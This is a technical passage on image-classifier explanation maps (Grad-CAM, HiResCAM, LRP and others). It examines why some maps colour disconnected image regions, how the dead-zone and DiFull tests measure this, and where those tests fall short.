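A network could in principle learn to disconnect a useless region by setting the right weights to zero, but ordinary training almost never makes them exactly zero. Relying on a region that carries no information does little to reduce the training error, but neither does replacing small weights with exact zeros. Weight decay, a common technique, shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, which moves unused weights towards zero without reaching it. In plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.0005, a weight that receives no other updates still has 61% of its original size after 100,000 steps.

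A further obstacle in convolutional networks is that they apply the same filters to every part of the image. Setting a filter to zero to disconnect one region would remove that filter everywhere. The network would instead have to disconnect the region in its later layers, where each cell already mixes the region with its surroundings.

In an early example, *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2019), the researchers used CIFAR-10, a set of $32 \times 32$ photographs in ten classes. They replaced the upper left $10 \times 10$ pixels of every training image with the same patch of random values and trained a convolutional network on the result. The patch could not help to tell the classes apart, and test accuracy hardly changed. Yet the plain gradient was consistently nonzero on the patch across the test images. The researchers told readers to look only at the inner $8 \times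 8$ square of the patch, because the $3 \times 3$ filters of the first layer mix the patch's border with real image content. Deeper layers mix over longer distances, so some of the gradient inside the square may come from cells that the network needs for nearby content.

Kim, Seo and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can be "untruthful" because they highlight a patch that is irrelevant to the task. The gradient is still correct, since a small change to the patch would change the class score. The patch was statistically irrelevant but functionally relevant. It also fails the last condition in the result of Raskutti and colleagues. The patch was identical in every training image, so there was nothing to learn about it, and the network never had to become insensitive to changes in it.

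More recently, researchers have found that uninformative regions can even receive unusually high scores. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 4,800 images of each. In one training set, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was informative. In another, it appeared on half of each, and in a third it was absent. The researchers then compared explanation maps for the same test images with and without the watermark.

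When the watermark was present, its area received about twice the average importance of the whole image, regardless of the training set. Without the watermark, the same area received roughly average importance. Whether the watermark had been informative or balanced during training explained at most 3% of the variation in these scores. The networks trained without watermarks gave the watermark the most importance. The networks trained on balanced data were almost equally accurate on test images with balanced watermarks and on test images without any.

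The study is limited as evidence about gradients because Clark and colleagues tested five other attribution methods, not the plain gradient, and do not report exact zeros. For some of those methods, the watermark's scores fell instead of rising when the researchers encoded dark pixels as large numbers and bright ones as small numbers, which suggests that the scores partly reflect the size of the pixel values. An uninformative watermark can also be useful to a network, which may need to detect it to subtract its effect from the animal underneath. Still, the study gives no reason to expect an exact zero in a region that was useless during training. When an explanation map is exactly zero over a large region, a missing connection, an inactive path on that image or the map's own processing is a more likely cause than the network having learned to ignore the region.

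## Why do some maps keep that zero and others lose it?

A mask that disconnects a cell makes the cell's gradient exactly zero. An explanation map keeps this zero if it multiplies the cell's activation (its value in a feature map) by the cell's own gradient. It usually loses the zero if it first averages the gradient over the whole feature map, because the average includes cells that are still connected.

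### Averaging or multiplying cell by cell

Let $A^f_{ij}$ be the activation of feature map $f$ at cell $(i,j)$, let $s$ be the class score, and let each feature map have $N$ cells. Before the usual clipping and rescaling, the two methods compute

$$\text{Grad-CAM}_{ij} = \sum_f \alpha^f A^f_{ij}, \qquad \alpha^f = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p,q} \frac{\partial s}{\partial A^f_{pq}},$$

$$\text{HiResCAM}_{ij} = \sum_f \frac{\partial s}{\partial A^f_{ij}}\, A^f_{ij}.$$

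The ingredients are the same. The only difference is that Grad-CAM replaces each cell's gradient with the average for its feature map.

Take a single feature map with four cells, and let the class score be the sum of the top two, so that $s = 3$. The activations and gradients are

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \frac{\partial s}{\partial A} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

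The average gradient is 0.5, which gives

$$\text{Grad-CAM} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 1.5 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{HiResCAM} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The Grad-CAM map is brightest at the bottom right, in a cell that has no effect on the score. If that cell's activation rose from 4 to 40, the score and the HiResCAM map would stay the same, but the cell's Grad-CAM value would rise from 2 to 20. If the Grad-CAM map were then rescaled to a maximum of 1, the two cells that determine the score would fall to 0.05 and 0.025 and look almost black.

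Draelos and Carin point out that Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by a single weight before summing the maps, so a negative weight reverses all of a map's signs. With many feature maps, the sum at a masked cell can be negative, and clipping then turns it into zero, but Grad-CAM is zero there only by coincidence.

Averaging can also hide cells that matter. If the gradients in the example were 1 in the top row and −1 in the bottom row, their average would be zero, so Grad-CAM would be zero everywhere, although all four cells affect the score.

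*Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) describes Grad-CAM's error as a violation of the dummy axiom, a rule from cooperative game theory that gives no credit to a player who never changes the result. Its counterexample is a function that measures the similarity of two images by averaging each image's feature maps and comparing the averages. Before the averaging, a mask removes the left half of one image's feature maps, but Grad-CAM still extends the positive scores from the right half of that image into the left half.

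This can mislead people who use the maps. Draelos and Carin show chest scans in which a model predicted two lung abnormalities. HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM on the same model highlighted the heart and the body wall. These two selected examples show that the methods can disagree about which organ mattered, but they don't show how often that happens.

### Theorem 1: random networks with a masked half

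Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that Grad-CAM is positive on average at masked cells in a simple random network. The network processes a greyscale image with pixel values between 0 and 1 in three steps:

1. A convolutional layer with $V$ filters of size $k \times k$, followed by a ReLU, produces $V$ feature maps of $h \times w$ cells.
2. Max pooling shrinks each feature map to $h' \times w'$ cells.
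3. One linear layer combines the pooled cells into the class score.

The linear layer's weights are zero for the lower half of the pooled cells ($h'$ is even). Its other weights and all the filter values are independent random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$. Theorem 1 states that if there are more than 20 filters, then for every cell $(i,j)$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Grad-CAM}_{ij}\big] \;\ge\; \frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}} \cdot \sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}} \cdot \frac{\tau^2}{hw} \cdot \lVert \mathbf{m} \rVert_2 .$$

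Here Grad-CAM includes the final clipping of negative values. The expectation is over the random weights, with the image fixed. The symbol $\mathbf{m}$ denotes the patch of the image that the filters cover at that cell, and $\lVert \mathbf{m} \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. This norm is the only factor that varies from cell to cell, and it is zero only if the patch is completely black.

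The other factors set the scale. The first grows roughly as $\sqrt{V}$, because more filters contribute to the sum. The factor $\tau^2$ appears because the filter values and the linear weights each contribute one $\tau$. The grid sizes enter because Grad-CAM averages the random weights over the feature map. Rescaling the map to a maximum of 1 removes these common factors. The bound contains nothing that distinguishes a masked cell from a connected one.

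The proof first holds the filters fixed. Each Grad-CAM weight is then an average of independent normal variables with mean zero, so the weighted sum at any cell is also normal with mean zero. Clipping replaces its negative values with zero, which raises the expectation from zero to $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation before clipping.

In any single random network, Grad-CAM is therefore equally likely to colour a masked cell with some nonzero activation or clip it to zero, so the theorem does not imply that it colours every such cell.

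The requirement of more than 20 filters comes from the method of proof. Taimeskhanov and colleagues use Chebyshev's inequality to show that the sum of the squared activations is at least half its mean with probability at least $1 - 20/V$. This bound is uninformative with 20 filters or fewer. But the exact expression they derive before that step is positive for any number of filters, provided the patch isn't black.

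In this network, Grad-CAM gives two identical patches the same value, even if one lies in the masked half. The filters produce the same activations at both positions, and Grad-CAM multiplies them by the same channel weights. This holds whether the network's weights are trained or random. HiResCAM is zero at every masked cell, whatever the network's weights, because the gradient there is zero.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem covers only networks at initialisation that have a single linear layer. They defend the restriction to initialisation by citing work showing that some networks stay close to their initial weights during training. Their trained masked VGG16 provides better evidence, since Grad-CAM coloured the dead zone there too.

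They defend the second limit by noting that a single linear layer has been the dominant design since ResNet. This defense is weaker than it sounds because a ResNet averages each feature map before the linear layer, so that layer has no separate weights for the lower half that anyone could set to zero.

### What HiResCAM guarantees

Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is exact under two conditions: it uses the last convolutional layer, and only one fully connected (dense) layer follows. The class score is then

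$$s = b + \sum_{i,j} \sum_f w^f_{ij} A^f_{ij},$$

where $b$ is a constant called the bias. The derivative of $s$ with respect to $A^f_{ij}$ is $w^f_{ij}$, so the inner sum is the HiResCAM value at cell $(i,j)$. Each value in the map is the amount that the cell adds to the class score, and all the values together add up to $s - b$. Setting a cell's activations to zero in every feature map lowers the score by exactly the cell's value in the map.

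In the four-cell example, the HiResCAM values add up to 3, the class score, while the Grad-CAM values add up to 5. Draelos and Carin compare HiResCAM to explaining a linear regression $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ by listing the terms $w_1x_1$ and $w_2x_2$.

The result is presented as a guarantee about the "locations" the model used, meaning cells in the last convolutional layer. The proof covers the step from those cells to the class score, but not the steps from the image to the cells, so a zero at a cell does not show that the model ignored the pixels underneath.

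Even for cells, the guarantee applies only to contributions on one image. A cell can contribute zero because its weights are zero, its activations are zero on that image, or its contributions from different feature maps cancel. Only zero weights make the cell irrelevant on every image.

### Several dense layers

VGG16 has three dense layers, so the proof does not apply to it. Draelos and Carin say so and recommend HiResCAM only for networks that end in a single dense layer.

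Part of the result still holds if the dense layers use ReLUs. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) note in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* that, for piecewise linear models, the products of gradient and input add up to the class score, apart from the biases. This is also true when the inputs are the activations of the last convolutional layer. But a cell's value may no longer equal the drop in the score when the cell is removed.

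For example, suppose two cells have activations $a = b = 2$ and the class score is $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 3)$, which equals 1. Both gradients are 1, so HiResCAM gives each cell a value of 2. But setting either activation to zero reduces the score to 0, a drop of only 1.

*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) explains this difference more generally. Cai treats the cells as players in a cooperative game whose payoff is the network's output. A player's Shapley value is the average change in the payoff when that player joins, over all possible joining orders. Cai approximates the network by a linear function around the current activations. Each cell then adds its gradient times its activation, whichever cells joined before it, so its Shapley value equals its HiResCAM value.

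The approximation is exact with one dense layer, because the score is linear in the activations, but it can be poor with more layers. In the two-cell example, neither cell raises the score alone, but together they raise it to 1. Each cell's true Shapley value is therefore 0.5, while the approximation gives 2.

A mask in the first dense layer cuts a cell off from the output, so its structural zero remains however many dense layers follow. HiResCAM is therefore exactly zero at the masked cells of the masked VGG16, even though Draelos and Carin's proof does not cover that network. A zero does not prove that a cell is masked, because the ReLUs in the dense layers can also block the gradient to a connected cell on a particular image.

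### Why the two methods agree after global average pooling

Many networks use global average pooling before the first dense layer. If only one dense layer follows, the class score is, apart from a bias,

$$s = \sum_f w^f \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j} A^f_{ij}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{\partial s}{\partial A^f_{ij}} = \frac{w^f}{N}$$

at every cell. Averaging equal gradients changes nothing, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same map. It also matches the original CAM method, which uses the weights $w^f$ directly, except for the constant factor $1/N$ that rescaling removes. *Grad-CAM* (2016), the paper that introduced the method, proves its agreement with CAM, and Draelos and Carin prove the same for HiResCAM. They list ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets as networks of this type. To compare the two methods at all, they had to build variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the pooling.

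Grad-CAM and HiResCAM also agree if several dense layers follow the pooling, because those layers receive only the average of each feature map, so the gradient is the same at every cell of a map. The agreement holds only at the layer directly before the pooling, since at earlier layers the gradient generally varies from cell to cell.

If the network in the four-cell example instead averaged the activations and doubled the average, every gradient would be 0.5 and the class score would be 5. Both methods would give values of 1 and 0.5 in the top row and 1.5 and 2 in the bottom row. Grad-CAM produced this same map for the original network, even though that network did not use the bottom row. For any network with one dense layer, Grad-CAM in effect explains a different network, one that replaces each weight with the average weight for its feature map.

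*A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) finds strikingly similar Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps for MobileNetV2, a small image classifier, and attributes this to its small final grid of 7 by 7 cells. But a small grid doesn't guarantee similar maps, since the two methods disagree on a grid of four cells. The cause here too is probably global average pooling, which the standard MobileNetV2 applies after its last feature maps. This pooling would make the methods agree on a grid of any size.

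Pooling over only some of the cells brings the disagreement back. Rao and colleagues arranged four images in a two-by-two grid and computed the class score from the cells of one image alone, so the gradient was zero at the cells of the other three. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the whole grid, which gives every cell the same weight, whether or not it is connected to the score. When a disconnected image showed the same class as the connected one, Grad-CAM highlighted both.

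### Other methods in the CAM family

The other CAM methods differ mainly in how they choose the weights. Those that use one weight per feature map generally lose the zero at a masked cell.

| Method | What multiplies the activation at a cell | One weight per feature map? | Always zero at a masked cell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | Yes | No |
| Grad-CAM++ | Weighted average of positive gradients | Yes | No |
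| XGradCAM | Average gradient, weighted by activation | Yes | No |
| ScoreCAM | Weight based on the class score for a masked image | Yes | No |
| AblationCAM | Relative drop in the class score without the feature map | Yes | No |
| EigenCAM | Weight from a principal component of the feature maps | Yes | No |
| HiResCAM | The cell's own gradient | No | Yes |
| Layer-CAM | The cell's own gradient, if positive | No | Yes |

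XGradCAM gives more weight to the gradients of strongly activated cells. In the four-cell example, the map's weight is the sum of gradient times activation divided by the sum of the activations, or $3/10$. This gives values of 0.6 and 0.3 in the top row and 0.9 and 1.2 in the bottom row. They add up to the class score of 3, but most of that total lies on the masked cells, so a correct total does not show that a map distributes the score correctly.

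AblationCAM removes a whole feature map and measures how much the class score falls, without using gradients. In the example, the score falls from 3 to 0, a relative drop of 1, so the explanation map is a copy of the activations. The measurement correctly shows that the feature map matters, but it cannot show which of its cells do.

ScoreCAM stretches each feature map to the size of the image, uses it to mask the image, and runs the network on the result. As Cai describes it, a softmax turns the resulting class scores into weights. Softmax weights are always positive and activations after a ReLU are never negative, so ScoreCAM's value is positive, however small, at every masked cell with any activation.

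Something similar happens when a method averages only positive gradients, as Grad-CAM++ does. No weight is then negative, so the feature maps cannot cancel at a masked cell. *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) reports that some implementations of ordinary Grad-CAM also average only positive gradients. As a result, two implementations of Grad-CAM can differ in whether such a cell is zero.

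EigenCAM loses the zero because its weights do not depend on later layers. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, it takes its weights from the principal components of the feature maps, which are the main patterns of variation in them, and does not use the class gradient. Adding a mask in a later layer of a trained network, without retraining it, would therefore not change the EigenCAM map.

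Layer-CAM keeps the zero because it works cell by cell. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues designed it in *LayerCAM* to produce usable maps at several layers, from coarse to fine. Unlike HiResCAM, it sets negative gradients to zero before multiplying gradients by activations. If two feature maps contribute 3 and −3 at a cell, HiResCAM gives 0 and Layer-CAM gives 3. Layer-CAM therefore avoids zeros caused by such cancellation, but its values no longer add up to the class score.

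Cai offers a reason to prefer averaging despite its errors. Gradients can be noisy or vanish, while feature maps reliably preserve the image's spatial structure, so using one weight per feature map retains more of that structure. This may well produce a better picture of an object, but it is a disadvantage when deciding whether a model uses a region, because the map also retains structure that the model ignores.

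*Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* proposes a cell-by-cell method that moves the activations in steps from a baseline, often zero, to their final values and averages each cell's gradient over those steps. A masked cell has a zero gradient at every step, so its score stays at zero, but a connected cell blocked by a ReLU at the final activations may still get a nonzero score from an earlier step.

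### Choosing how much to average in segmentation

The choice matters more in segmentation, because people often want to explain the labels in one part of the image, and distant cells may have no path to those outputs. Seg-Grad-CAM adds up the class scores over the chosen region, then averages the gradient over each whole feature map, as Grad-CAM does. Hasany, Petitjean and Mériaudeau object in *Seg-XRes-CAM* that this gives the top left and bottom right corners the same weight, even though a region in the bottom right is unlikely to depend on the top left.

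Their alternative pools the gradient over small windows, stretches the result back to the size of the feature map, and multiplies it by the activations. A window of one cell gives HiResCAM, and a window as large as the feature map, with average pooling, gives Grad-CAM. For window sizes in between, if each pooled value is copied back to its window, a disconnected cell is sure to stay at zero only if the whole window is disconnected. In the four-cell example, averaging within each row would keep the zeros in the bottom row, while averaging within each column would give every cell a weight of 0.5.

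Hasany and colleagues tried windows two and four cells wide on a few natural and medical images. They kept only the highlighted part of each image and checked whether the network still predicted the same labels in the chosen region. Taking the maximum gradient in each window kept more of the image and preserved the prediction better than taking the average, which failed completely in some cases. Their maps tended to be too fine to include everything the network needed for its prediction. They tested too few images to establish which window size or type of pooling is best. A larger window includes more context, but it is also more likely to give colour to disconnected cells.

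## How well do maps with exact zeros score on strict tests?

Cell-by-cell maps such as HiResCAM get perfect scores on tests that penalise any colour in disconnected parts of an image. The zero weights that disconnect a region also force the map to be zero there, so these scores are less impressive than they look. The tests are more informative about the methods that fail them, including several popular ones.

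### The dead-zone test

Taimeskhanov and colleagues designed their test for the masked VGG16, whose class scores cannot depend on the bottom 54 rows of a 224-row image. They wanted images with an animal both in those rows and in the rest of the image, so they drew 100 classes at random from the first 398 ImageNet labels, which are all animals. They then made two sets of 100 images, each with one image per class.

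Each image in the first set, STACK-MIX, joins two validation photographs of the same class. The top 170 rows come from one and the bottom 54 from the other, which leaves a visible seam. For the second set, STACK-GEN, the researchers used ChatGPT and the image generator DALL·E 3 to produce more realistic pictures of one animal stacked on another of the same kind. They then cropped each picture so that one animal was mostly in the dead zone and the other was above it.

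Repeating the class makes the test hard for methods that use one weight per feature map, because a weight that highlights the upper animal tends to highlight the lower one too.

For each image, the researchers explained the class that the network predicted, stretched the map $\Lambda$ to the size of the image, and calculated

$$\mu(\Lambda) = \frac{\lVert \Lambda_{171:224} \rVert_2}{\lVert \Lambda \rVert_2}.$$

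The numerator covers only the rows in the dead zone. The norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared values. $\mu$ is 0 if the dead zone has no colour and 1 if all the colour is there. A map with the same value everywhere has $\mu = \sqrt{54/224} \approx 0.49$.

The table gives the published results, multiplied by 100. The ± figures appear to be standard deviations across images. The last column converts each STACK-MIX average into the brightness the dead zone would have, relative to the rest of the image, if the map had one constant value inside it and another outside.

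| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN | Relative brightness of dead zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0 |
| ScoreCAM | 19.9 ± 10.3 | 18.5 ± 10.6 | 0.36 |
| AblationCAM | 21.0 ± 9.9 | 20.8 ± 9.6 | 0.38 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 ± 13.4 | 21.6 ± 11.6 | 0.41 |
| XGradCAM | 23.8 ± 9.0 | 22.8 ± 9.0 | 0.43 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 ± 8.1 | 28.5 ± 7.9 | 0.53 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 ± 7.9 | 32.0 ± 7.8 | 0.61 |
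| EigenCAM | 51.7 ± 19.7 | 55.8 ± 21.6 | 1.07 |
| Uniform map | 49.1 | 49.1 | 1 |

Opti-CAM searches for the feature-map weights that keep the class score as high as possible when the resulting map masks the image. The researchers had to adjust its search settings for their network, so its result may depend partly on those settings.

EigenCAM does slightly worse than a uniform map, as expected, because it ignores the layers where the mask is. The other failing methods do better than a uniform map, but not necessarily because they partly detect the dead zone. In STACK-MIX, the dead zone always contains the bottom quarter of a photograph, and the subjects of ImageNet photographs are usually centred, so the feature maps may be weaker there anyway. A comparison with the unmasked network could settle this, but the published table doesn't include one.

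The measure is also lenient. The mask covers nine rows of cells, but only about the bottom three and a half lie over the dead zone. The masked cells above those rows also have no effect on the score, yet a map can colour them without penalty.

### DiFull, GridPG and DiPart

Another test, which Rao and colleagues introduced in 2022, works on existing networks without retraining. They call it DiFull because it fully disconnects parts of the input. They selected photographs that a pretrained classifier recognised with at least 99% confidence and arranged them in two-by-two grids. The convolutional layers process each photograph separately, and each photograph has its own classification head, a copy of the network's final stage. The class score from the top left head therefore depends only on the top left photograph.

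The top left and bottom right photographs show the same class, while the other two show different classes. The researchers explained the scores from these two corners, which gave 2,000 maps per method from 1,000 grids. If $A^+(p)$ is the positive part of the map at pixel $p$, the localisation score for photograph $x_i$ is

$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in x_i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{j=1}^{4} \sum_{p \in x_j} A^+(p)}.$$

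The score is the share of the positive colour that falls on the correct photograph. A perfect map scores 1 and a uniform map scores 0.25, the chance level. A map that colours only the two photographs of the repeated class, and colours them equally, scores 0.5.

GridPG, the grid pointing game, is an older test that uses the same localisation score but doesn't disconnect any photograph from the class scores. The network processes a whole grid of four photographs, each showing a different class, and produces one score per class. Any photograph can affect any score, so colour on the wrong photograph isn't necessarily an error. Rao and colleagues show a grid with two breeds of dog in which the score for one breed depended on features of the other dog, so a map that highlights both dogs may be correct.

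DiPart is a compromise between these two tests. Each photograph has its own classification head, but the convolutional layers process the whole grid, so cells near a border can depend on the neighbouring photograph. Every method scores close to its DiFull result.

### Which methods pass

The 2022 experiments used VGG11 and ResNet-18. In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), Rao, Böhle and Schiele extended them to seven networks, including VGG19 and ResNet-152, and found the same pattern.

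Gradient-based methods score nearly perfectly on DiFull, whether researchers apply them at the pixels or at a later layer. These methods include the plain gradient, gradient times input, and integrated gradients, which averages gradients over a series of images between a baseline and the real image. Layer-CAM also passes. For all these methods, the gradient is exactly zero at the disconnected photographs.

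Rao and colleagues attribute the small losses at later layers to upsampling. Bilinear interpolation blends neighbouring cells, so a coloured cell at the border spreads half a cell's width into the next photograph. ResNet's last feature maps have $7 \times 7$ cells per photograph. If every connected cell had the same positive value and every disconnected cell were zero, interpolation would lower the localisation score from 1 to about 0.96. HiResCAM has no such loss in the dead-zone test because its colour ends at row 88, well above the dead zone.

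Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, AblationCAM and ScoreCAM fail on DiFull because they highlight both photographs of the repeated class. Even at the last convolutional layer, where they work best, they score lower on DiFull than on GridPG, which has no repeated class.

Two other methods, occlusion and RISE, measure how the output changes when parts of the image are hidden. Occlusion slides a small square across the image and records the change at each position. It does well on DiFull because hiding a disconnected photograph does not change the output. It scores slightly lower at later layers, where the square is large compared with the grid of cells and more often covers both sides of a border.

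RISE hides many random parts of the image at once and combines the masks according to their effect on the output. A disconnected pixel gets credit whenever it shares an influential mask with connected pixels. With 1,000 masks per image, the maps are noisy and RISE scores poorly, even though it doesn't average any gradients.

GridPG ranks the methods very differently. Gradient times input and integrated gradients are nearly perfect on DiFull, but on GridPG, when applied at the pixels, they put positive values on the wrong photographs almost as often as on the right one. When applied at the last convolutional layer, they do about as well as Grad-CAM on GridPG.

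This last result suggests that HiResCAM would do well on GridPG too, even though GridPG has no zero weights to guarantee a good score. Gradient times input at the last convolutional layer, summed over the feature maps, is the same calculation as HiResCAM before clipping. The evidence comes mainly from the VGG networks, because ResNet's global average pooling makes HiResCAM and Grad-CAM identical at that layer.

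Rao and colleagues also tried blurring the pixel-level maps, which greatly improved the GridPG scores on VGG networks. With a blur window 257 pixels wide, integrated gradients did better than Grad-CAM at the last layer. The DiFull scores fell slightly because the blur spread colour across the borders, so a change that makes a map more useful can still cause a small loss on DiFull.

### Why the perfect scores are guaranteed

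HiResCAM's result of 0.0 ± 0.0 follows from its formula, which multiplies each activation by a gradient that the mask has set to zero. The product is zero whatever the activation is, so HiResCAM would get the same score with random weights, different training data or unrelated images. The standard deviation is zero because no image could have produced a different result. The test can still reveal a bug in the software, but passing it isn't new evidence that HiResCAM explains the network well.

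The same applies to gradient-based methods on DiFull. Rao and colleagues set the connections to zero, and the methods display, average or multiply by the resulting gradients.

A useless map can also pass. A map that lit only the same pixel near the top left corner of every image would have a $\mu$ of 0 and a localisation score of 1 for the top left photograph. Erasing the bottom 54 rows of an EigenCAM map would lower $\mu$ from about 0.52 to 0 without improving the rest of the map. A completely black map does not pass, because both measures become zero divided by zero. Rao and colleagues set the localisation score to 0 in that case.

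The tests check only part of what people want from an explanation. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, requires a faithful map to identify every region that substantially influences the output and no others. DiFull and the dead-zone test check only whether a map excludes regions with no influence at all. They don't penalise a map for leaving out regions that the network uses, such as the connected rows that HiResCAM leaves blank above the dead zone.

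Rao and colleagues call high localisation on DiFull "a necessary condition for a good attribution method, but not a sufficient condition". They describe DiFull as a coarse sanity check that cannot evaluate how a method distributes colour within the correct photograph.

### Why the tests are still worth running

Usually nobody knows what a correct explanation map looks like, and both tests solve this problem. *HiLRP* (2026) says the field relies on surrogate criteria because it lacks this ground truth. One such criterion, faithfulness correlation, compares the scores of image regions with the change in output from altering those regions. In a comparison of 14 methods on 10 architectures, *HiLRP* found that faithfulness correlation was indistinguishable from noise wherever it could be calculated.

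Another common approach compares maps with the outlines of objects. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) does this for 13 methods on 8 networks, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs with segmentation masks. But if a network uses the background, a correct map should colour pixels outside the object, whereas colour in a disconnected region is wrong whatever the network has learned.

The tests also find errors that other checks miss. Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that Grad-CAM passes the well-known randomisation check, which tests whether a map changes when random values replace the network's trained weights. But Grad-CAM still colours the dead zone.

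The failures matter most for networks that rely on a fixed part of the image, a case that Rao and colleagues mention. If a network uses only the upper half of a scan and Grad-CAM highlights an abnormality in the lower half, a doctor could wrongly conclude that the network used the abnormality.

Both tests show that these errors can be large, but not how often they occur with ordinary images and unmodified networks. The dead-zone results come from one network and 200 constructed images, and both tests use deliberately repeated classes.

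### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did best overall in the 2023 experiments, with high scores on both GridPG and DiFull. It passes the class score backwards through the network, and each unit divides what it receives among the units that feed it, according to their contributions. The best version used the $z^+$ rule, which counts only positive contributions, in most convolutional layers. Other settings did much worse on GridPG, particularly for maps computed at the input pixels.

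Rao and colleagues show that LRP with this rule can still assign almost all of its relevance to pixels that have no influence. The problem is that LRP is not implementation invariant. Its maps depend on how the calculation is written, so two networks that give the same output for every input can get different maps.

To demonstrate this, the researchers inserted an extra layer before the classification head of a network in the DiFull setting. The layer passes on everything the head used before and adds two units, one equal to the sum of all the disconnected activations and the other to minus that sum. The two units always cancel, so the output never changes.

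Suppose the connected cells contribute 2 to the class score and the disconnected activations add up to 18. The rewritten network computes

$$s = 2 + 18 - 18 = 2.$$

The $z^+$ rule ignores the −18 and divides the score of 2 between the two positive contributions in the ratio 2 to 18. The disconnected cells receive 1.8, or 90% of the total, although they received nothing in the original network. Their gradient is zero in both versions, since in the rewritten one it is $1 - 1 = 0$.

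The disconnected cells still have no effect on the rewritten network's output for any input, because their contributions always cancel. LRP's good score on DiFull therefore depends on how the network is written, unlike the gradient's score, which depends only on the function the network computes.

No one is likely to write a network like this by accident, so the example doesn't suggest that LRP usually makes such large errors. But more ordinary choices can also change an LRP map. For example, software can merge a batch normalisation layer, which rescales values inside the network, with a neighbouring layer or replace it with an equivalent $1 \times 1$ convolution. Either change may alter how LRP distributes relevance.

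### Tests on vision transformers

Rao and colleagues left vision transformers to future work, and strict tests of this kind on transformers remain rare. Masking some patches at the last layer, as in the masked VGG16, would leave no dead pixels in a transformer with unrestricted attention, because every patch is connected to all the others. A test would have to keep the regions separate from the start. DiFull could do this by processing each photograph separately, since attention cannot connect patches in different runs of the network.

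*Does Explainability Transfer?* covers transformers as well as convolutional networks, but it measures localisation with segmentation masks, which cannot prove that a particular coloured area of a map is wrong.

The closest recent equivalent to a disconnection test concerns a different type of explanation. *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) examines transformers that classify an image by adding up evidence from separate parts, such as a bird's head and wing, and report how much evidence each part provided. The paper tests whether the evidence reported for each part really came from that part.

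They first isolated each part in trained models by removing all other patches from the sequence. On CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, accuracy fell by 33 percentage points for two models, 40 and 48 for two others, and 82 for a fifth, ProtoViT. The models had relied on information that attention brought in from elsewhere in the image. Some of the loss could have occurred because isolation gives a network inputs unlike those it saw in training, but retraining the last layers under isolation recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

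In a second test, the researchers covered a part with the image's average colour and measured how much evidence the model still assigned to it. Existing models kept 75–95% of the evidence. Some of this could come from the covered patch itself, because its shape and position can still affect a network, as Rao and colleagues point out in describing DiFull. The researchers' own model kept only 3%, all of which must come from the covered patch because the model processes each part separately.

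They also measured how much a part's evidence changed when they removed the other parts. Their model scores exactly zero on this measure by construction, as HiResCAM does in the dead zone. The rank correlation between a part's reported evidence and the effect of removing that part is more informative. It was 0.94 for their model and at most 0.34 for the others. Their model's class score is a sum of terms for single parts and pairs of parts, which makes a high correlation likely but doesn't guarantee it. Unlike the dead-zone test, this correlation also penalises a model for assigning too little evidence to a part that matters.

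## How can a map be zero over pixels the model does use?

CAM methods compute a value for each cell of a late feature map and then stretch the result over the image. A zero cell therefore makes the map zero over a whole patch of the image, even if the pixels in that patch affect the class score through other cells. Zeros can also appear when a method sets negative values to zero, multiplies by an activation or pixel value of zero, or adds contributions that cancel. In all these cases, the gradient at the pixels may still be nonzero.

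### The masked VGG16: 61% against 24%

Taimeskhanov and colleagues trained a masked network whose dead zone begins at pixel row 171 and covers 24% of the image. Its HiResCAM maps are zero from row 89 down, which is 61% of the image. Rows 89 to 170 lie above the dead zone, so they can change the class score, yet they are zero in every map. They make up 82 of the 170 connected rows, or 48%.

Interpolation determines where the colour ends. The fifth row of cells, the last connected one, is centred between pixel rows 72 and 73, and the sixth is centred between rows 88 and 89. The map changes linearly between these two centres. If a cell in the fifth row is 1 and the masked cell below it is 0, the map falls to 0.53 at pixel row 80 and 0.03 at row 88. From row 89 on, the map is 0 because it interpolates only between zeros.

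The influence of the pixels ends much lower, at row 170, because the receptive fields of the fifth row of cells reach that far.

The black band matters, though less than its area suggests. If every connected weight were 1 and every pooling layer added its inputs, a pixel's gradient would equal the number of paths from it to the class score. About a tenth of all paths would start in rows 89 to 170. A pixel in row 89 would have over 40% as many paths as the best-connected pixel in its column, while a pixel in row 170 would have very few. Trained weights could change these proportions considerably.

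### A cell is not the patch beneath it

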